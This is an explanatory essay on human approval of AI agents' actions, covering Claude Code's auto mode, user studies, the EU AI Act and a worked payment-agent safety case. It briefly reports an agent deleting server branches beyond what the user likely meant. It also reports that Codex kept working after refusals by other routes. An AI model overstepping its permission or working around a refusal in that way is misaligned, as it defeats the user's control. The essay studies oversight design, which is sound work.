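Even a perfect comparison with the average user would not show that auto mode is safer for someone who refuses to delegate because she wants to check each action. People would catch about 14% of dangerous commands if one person in seven read every request carefully and the rest read none, or if everyone noticed one dangerous command in seven. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the experiment can't distinguish these two populations. In the first, switching everyone to auto mode would help six people in seven and could harm the careful reader.

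The experiment suggests that careful people would lose little protection from obvious dangers by relying on the check, which caught 137 of the 143 commands that testers caught. But many real dangers depend on what the user meant. In one case from the company's incident log, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of the code. The agent deleted branches from the server, but she may have meant only the copies on her own machine. The check has to infer her intent, which she already knows, from her messages.

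An earlier version of the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than Anthropic's staff wanted. In most of the misses that the company examined, the check identified the danger but misclassified something the user had said as permission. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. To do better than the check, that person would have to catch more than 83% of actions like these 52, or more than 89% of commands like those in the experiment. None of these studies measures whether people who insist on control catch that many. The sample of 52 is also somewhat biased in favour of human reviewers, because some of the actions were included when an employee refused them.

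Reading each request carefully is sometimes not enough. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the request didn't make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script could contain anything. A developer would have to read the script to make an informed decision, and few people will do that a hundred times a day.

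Reviewing each action also takes time. Yan's participants needed about eight seconds per decision when they had to review every action, and they still allowed 40% of the unrequested ones. At that pace, 100 requests would take about 13 minutes, and careful reading would take longer. Anthropic reports that auto mode users in teams and larger companies complete about 25% more code changes, although developers who were already more productive may have been quicker to adopt it.

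### What developers say about their own decisions

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permission requests. Of these, 22.4% refused on principle to give blanket permission and preferred to answer each request. Nearly half (47.7%) believed they read requests carefully, while 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third (33.6%) had become less careful over time.

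The paid testers caught so few dangerous commands that it is hard to believe half of all developers really read requests carefully. People may overestimate their own care, or may read carefully without recognising the danger. Volunteers for a study of permissions may also care more about the subject than most developers do. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) studied a much smaller group, in which only 3 of 16 agent users said they read requests carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" simply to stop the requests.

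In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of practitioners said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% at unexpected requests. If so, they do the opposite of the pilots, who complied less where complying would have helped most. But in the experiment, a clearly dangerous command rarely prompted a closer look, though it should have.

Some evidence also suggests that reviewers are more likely to miss the most severe failures. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) showed 73 experienced users descriptions of ways agents depart from what people expect. The failures participants rated most severe were also those they considered hardest to notice. These are opinions about scenarios rather than measured detection rates, but they suggest that a reviewer's average miss rate could understate the harm caused by the failures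 she misses.

Many developers check an agent's code more carefully than its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for the others was 67%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Code review can't replace close review of actions, because a command that copies a password to another server may leave no trace in the finished code.

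Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who inspected line-by-line changes to the code reported less careless approval of four types of action, including destructive commands. These findings rely on self-reports, and the researchers discarded about two-thirds of the original 583 submissions, mostly because people had finished too quickly.

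Wu and colleagues also asked developers how much autonomy they gave agents for 11 kinds of work. They used a five-point scale because people in the pilot had trouble with the five user roles that Feng and colleagues propose. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in the answers, while differences between kinds of work explained only 2.1%. A manufacturer therefore can't assume that people will supervise closely just because a task is sensitive. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to review requests less closely, and they didn't add safeguards to compensate.

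Approving a request doesn't always show what a developer wants. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect tiredness or a deadline, so software that learns from them could turn a lapse in attention into a permanent rule. Refusing a command doesn't necessarily stop an agent from pursuing the same end with another. One interviewee refused several requests from a different agent, OpenAI's Codex, which then stopped asking but carried on working. He couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the limits he had set.

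### Making the automated check the default

Anthropic first released auto mode as an optional preview, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code*. On 14 August 2026 it became the default for new sessions on individual and Team plans. Anthropic's documentation now lists it as the default on every plan for recent versions of Claude Code in the terminal and VS Code, except for some organisations that handle health data. In October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its other apps, whose users are less likely to be software developers.

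Users who had saved a different setting keep it, though Claude Code may show them a one-time prompt offering to switch. Everyone else starts in auto mode and gets a notice the first time. Administrators can set another default for their organisation or turn auto mode off.

Changing the default from manual approval should help people who left the settings alone and approved requests without reading them. It may do less for developers who saved bypass as their default, who have the most to gain, because they can decline the switch and keep working with almost no checks. It can also surprise developers who deliberately chose to approve each action. They had no reason to save that choice while it was the default, so their settings look the same as those of someone who never thought about it. A developer who misses the notice may believe she is still approving each action when she has delegated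 most of them.

Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers rely on. A developer can switch to manual approval for such work, or stay in auto mode and add a rule that certain commands always need her approval. She can also block those commands completely with a rule that applies even in bypass mode. Telling the agent not to do something is less reliable, because the instruction can be lost when the software condenses a long conversation.

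If she has only a few important commands to approve, she may pay more attention to each, as the testers did early in their sessions. But even then, the testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands. A command that matches one of her approval rules also goes to her instead of the automated check, so she has to catch whatever the check would have caught. Developers on safety-critical systems may not be careful enough to do that. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, they reported approving six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did.

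## Designing oversight and a safety case for users who differ

A company whose customers range from careful reviewers to people who approve everything has to decide how much choice, if any, to give them. Philosophers disagree about whether giving them none is acceptable, and the answer depends largely on who gets hurt when a person refuses to delegate.

### Should people be free to refuse?

Sparrow and Howard (2017), in *When human beings are like drunk robots*, argue that manual driving should eventually be illegal. People may have a right to risk their own lives, but they have a much weaker right to endanger others who haven't consented. Once cars that need no supervision endanger third parties less than human drivers do, anyone who drives manually adds an unnecessary risk, much as a drunk driver does now. Because people keep cars for years, Sparrow and Howard expect lawmakers to ban manual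 driving first in new cars, or only in cars that can drive themselves.

Waymo's record with pedestrians supports Sparrow and Howard's premise about third parties, at least in comparison with the average driver. But they acknowledge that a small share of drivers cause most deaths, so a car could be safer than the average driver and still more dangerous than most. They reply that engineers will close this gap quickly, and that delay would risk many lives to protect a few. This is a good reason to allow the cars on the road but a weaker one to ban human driving, since a ban could force a careful driver to use a machine that endangers others more than she does.

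Societies also accept many avoidable risks to others. Sparrow and Howard concede that lower speed limits would save lives, so a ban needs evidence that the extra risk is large as well as avoidable. The evidence also has to come from traffic as it is now, because in the coupling model the first people to delegate made the road slightly more dangerous. The argument covers only cars that need no supervision. Sparrow and Howard think supervised automation is dangerous because ordinary drivers become inattentive, so they give no reason to make anyone use Tesla's current system.

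Bhargava and Berkey (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, reach a similar conclusion by comparing automated cars with compulsory vaccination, and would also ban the sale of new ordinary cars. The comparison works best where coupling is strong, because refusing a vaccine can also endanger others. It also suggests exemptions for roads that are unsuitable for automated cars, like those for people who can't safely be vaccinated.

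Patients who refuse AI mostly risk their own health. In *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, Ploug and Holm (2022) argue that patients diagnosed with AI's help should be entitled to a second opinion, though not necessarily from a doctor. They had earlier defended a right to withdraw from AI diagnosis and treatment planning altogether, arguing that doctors help patients form and act on their own preferences, that AI can be biased and hard to explain, and that people can rationally worry about its future effects on society. According to the Royal Society of Medicine, a later commentary with Ploug as lead author calls for patients to be able to give or withdraw consent.

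Patients' worries about society are an awkward basis for a right to refuse AI, because if only rational worries counted, a hospital might have to judge each patient's politics or religion. A simpler basis is that patients may decide what happens to them, whatever their reasons, as long as the burden on other patients isn't too great.

The Swedish breast-screening trial gives an idea of how much extra work refusals create. AI reduced the number of readings from two per scan to about 1.1, so a woman who insisted on two radiologists and no AI would need about 0.9 extra readings. If 10% of women refused, a hospital would still save about 40% of its readings, compared with 44% if nobody did. If half refused, it would save only 22%, and other patients might wait longer. A hospital can therefore easily respect a few refusals but may have to limit them if they become common.

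A doctor who declines to use AI can't rely on the same right, because the patient bears the risk. Her reason has to be that she expects the patient to do better without it.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act gives the people who oversee a high-risk AI system, not everyone it affects, the power to refuse its use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, these overseers must be able to decide in any situation not to use the system, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop it and leave it in a safe state. For example, a hospital could assign these powers to a radiologist, but the article gives her patient no right to refuse the system's use.

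Overseers often protect other people, so the power to override a system isn't enough if overseers use it badly. Article 14 also requires that people can oversee the system "effectively" and can stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, but it sets no minimum for how many errors they must catch. Approval would be hard to call effective if reviewers caught only 14% of dangerous actions, as in Anthropic's experiment.

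These requirements don't apply yet. According to the law firm Cooley, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards companies would use to show compliance weren't ready. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management.

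Many agents may fall outside Article 14 even then. The part of Annex III reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu lists two financial uses, judging creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance. An agent that pays a person's bills does neither, so its maker would probably have to adopt these protections voluntarily.

### What existing guidance asks about users

UL 4600 is a standard for the safety cases of self-driving vehicles. The current edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), assumes that nobody supervises the vehicle. It covers foreseeable misuse and encounters with pedestrians, but not whether a human driver stays alert.

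Suppose a car is designed to give 10 seconds' warning before it hands over control. Under the detailed scope of UL 4600 (UL, 2023), the safety case must show that the driver gets the full 10 seconds and that the brake pedal works afterwards. The standard doesn't cover whether 10 seconds is long enough, or how safe the car is once the driver has control. A company could therefore meet the standard without learning anything about how well its customers take over.

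Under the standard, a company may exclude snow from the conditions its vehicle is designed for, but it must argue that doing so doesn't create an unacceptable risk, for example because unexpected snow is rare and the vehicle can stop in its lane. Applying the same rule to users would help with refusal. A company could design an agent for people who delegate, provided it also showed what happens when a customer doesn't.

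Published safety-case templates for AI mostly concern the system itself. The templates Lee and colleagues survey include one for arguing that a model lacks dangerous cyberattack abilities, and others for the hazards, safety monitors and sensors of autonomous vehicles. Their own templates add ways to handle frequent model updates and systems that have no certified baseline. Lee and colleagues also propose linking safety claims to live measurements, which suits a mixed population of users well. If a claim assumes that reviewers catch one bad request in five, the company can keep measuring that share after release and withdraw the claim if the share falls.

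Guidance on agents increasingly recommends graduated autonomy, in which an agent does routine work alone but needs approval for actions that are irreversible, unusual or high-stakes. This protects a careful reviewer much more than someone who approves every request without reading it. Other recommended controls, such as a stop mechanism that the agent can't disable, depend much less on the user.

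### How approving can weaken the approver

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) say in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the way companies now design agents makes people worse at overseeing them. A user has to follow a fast stream of actions, judge each request as an expert would, and do her own work. Because the agent does most of the task, they argue, she gradually loses the skill and awareness she would need to step in.

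They also describe a possible feedback loop. Tired users may approve whatever reads smoothly. If developers then train agents on those approvals, the agents will learn to write plans that are easy to approve, whether or not the plans are safe.

The paper takes a position without testing it, and much of its evidence comes from older automation and chatbots. Anthropic's testers got worse during a session, which supports part of the argument, but they did badly from the start, so keeping people fresh would not be enough to make their approval reliable.

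Mitchell and colleagues suggest many remedies, including grouping related actions into one review and having people regularly do the task without AI. They also suggest planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, and watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same. They acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that users may dislike designs that make them rely less on AI. If the extra effort leads some reviewers to delegate everything, total risk could rise even though the remaining reviewers catch more errors. A company should therefore include people who stop reviewing when it assesses these measures.

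### A worked safety case for a payment agent

Suppose a company sells an agent that pays household bills and small-business invoices from the user's bank account. **All numbers in this example are invented.** Of the company's users, 60% let the agent pay without asking, 30% approve each payment, and 10% pay mostly by hand in the same app. The average number of payments per person is the same in all three groups. A payment is wrong if it goes to the wrong recipient or is for the wrong amount, and the user doesn't get the money back.

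Left alone, the agent would get 50 of every 100,000 payments wrong. An automatic check of the recipient and amount stops 80% of these errors, so 10 get through for delegators. People who approve each payment catch 20% of what the check misses, which leaves 8. Manual users make more slips and fall for more fake invoices, and 30 of their payments go wrong even with the check. The average per 100,000 payments is therefore

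0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.1 × 30 = 11.4

The company and its bank have agreed that the average must not exceed 12. An average within that limit could hide a serious problem in a small group, so the company also makes five narrower claims in its safety case.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption about users | Sign that the assumption has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegators have at most 12 wrong payments per 100,000 | A trial that randomly assigns volunteers to full delegation, with every payment checked against its invoice | Their bills resemble those in the trial | Payments to new recipients are much more common than in the trial |
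| People who approve each payment have at most 9 | Planted false requests that can't send money | They catch at least 10% of the errors that pass the check | They catch less than 10% of the planted requests |
| Manual users have at most 35 | Bank records from before and after release | They are in practice at paying by hand | People who return to manual payment after months of delegating make more errors than those who never left |
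| In the week after a change of mode, at most 50 payments per 100,000 go wrong | Tests of every change of mode while payments are pending | They know what the agent has already scheduled | More than 5% answer wrongly when the app asks what is pending |
| The check stops at least 79% of the agent's errors, whatever the mix of users | A replay of past payments with half of users' scam reports removed | People who look at their payments keep reporting scams | Reports per 100,000 payments fall by a quarter |

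The overall limit is still necessary. If the first three groups were all exactly at their own limits, the average would be 13.4.

The claim about approval is the hardest to test with real errors. If this group makes 300,000 payments a day, only about 30 wrong ones get past the check, and the company learns of a missed one only if somebody complains. Testing with planted requests is quicker, and about 1,500 of them would be enough to measure a 20% catch rate to within 2 percentage points. The company should tell users that it plants requests, but some will then watch for the tests, so the measured rate is probably higher than the rate for real errors.

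Errors can occur when a user turns delegation off or on. Suppose the agent has scheduled a user's rent for the 1st, and on the 30th she turns delegation off and pays by hand. Unless turning it off cancels the scheduled payment, her landlord gets paid twice. Or suppose she has left three payment requests unanswered because they looked suspicious. If she then turns on full delegation, the agent might pay all three, so requests made before the change should still need her approval. The company should count a double payment against the agent even if she made the second payment herself, for the same reason that a crash just after a driver takes over can count against the car.

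The last claim in the table covers how the groups affect each other. The automatic check uses a list of known scams, which grows when users report suspicious invoices. Users who refuse to delegate look at each payment and make most of those reports, which makes delegators safer.

### When more people delegate

Suppose that a year later 80% of users delegate, 15% approve each payment and 5% pay by hand. The table shows what each group contributes to the average number of wrong payments per 100,000.

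| Group | Original shares | New shares, same error rates | New shares, weaker check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegators | 6.0 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Approve each payment | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Manual | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Total | 11.4 | 10.7 | 13.0 |

If each group's error rate stays the same, the total falls by 6%. Users who stop approving payments raise the risk slightly, but former manual users lower it by more.

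The last column accounts for the loss of scam reports. Half as many people now look at their payments, so they report fewer scams, and the check stops 75% of the agent's errors instead of 80%. The rate rises to 12.5 for delegators and 10 for people who approve each payment, and the total rises by 14% and exceeds the overall limit. Even a drop from 80% to about 78.5% would cancel the benefit of the new shares. The company could prevent this by paying staff to look for scams before the reports decline.

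Selection could also reverse the result. Perhaps the manual users who switched had avoided the agent because their bills were unusual. If the agent gets 30 of every 100,000 of their payments wrong, they are no safer than before, and the total with an unchanged check is 11.7 instead of 10.7, slightly worse than the original 11.4.

The company should also avoid moving everybody at once. If it changed the default and all the new delegators switched within a month, nearly 5% of that month's payments would be made in the week after a user changed mode. At 50 errors per 100,000 payments in that week, the month's overall error rate would be about 12.5 per 100,000, even with the check at full strength.

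A single day could be much worse than these averages suggest. Suppose users make a million payments a day, and a faulty update sends 5% of the agent's payments to the wrong account in a way the check can't detect. About 1,750 payments would go wrong each hour with the original shares, as many as in 15 ordinary days, and about 1,900 with the new shares. If the fault also made the requests look convincing, reviewers would tend to miss it together, much as two pilots' failures to follow commands tend to coincide. Stopping the agent for everyone within 10 minutes would limit the damage to roughly 300 wrong payments with either set of shares.

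### Which protections must apply to everyone

A person who pays by hand in this example has three times a delegator's error rate, but she mostly risks her own money, so her error rate isn't a good enough reason to make her delegate. Sparrow and Howard's argument would have some force if the bank refunded fraud victims and spread the cost among all its customers. Even then, the bank could let manual users keep refusing to delegate and ask them to bear part of each loss.

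Protections that other people depend on are different, and users should not be able to switch them off.

| Protection | Who can change it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic check of recipient and amount | Nobody can turn it off, even for manual payments | A scam that works on one user will soon reach others |
| Stop for all the agent's payments | Only the company and the bank | One fault can affect thousands of accounts |
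| Handling of pending payments after a change of mode | Nobody | Users can't easily see the danger, and recipients may also lose money |
| Daily limit on a shared account | All the account holders together | One person could lose another's money |
| Daily limit on a personal account | The user, with a day's delay before an increase | She risks her own money but may be acting under pressure from a scammer |
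| Approving every payment, only new recipients, or none | The user | She mostly bears the risk herself |

Stopping the agent affects every user at once. Manual payments should continue so people can still pay their rent. But the 95% of users who normally rely on the agent would need the manual screens, and many would be out of practice. The company therefore has to test those screens on people who rarely use them, as well as on the 5% who prefer them.

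Users who approve each payment should also be able to decline the planted requests, since these are a form of surveillance. The company would then have no evidence that users who decline catch errors, so its safety case should assume they have the same error rate as delegators. With the original shares, the company can do this and still meet the limit of 12.0, because the average would be exactly 12.0 if nobody who approved payments caught any errors.
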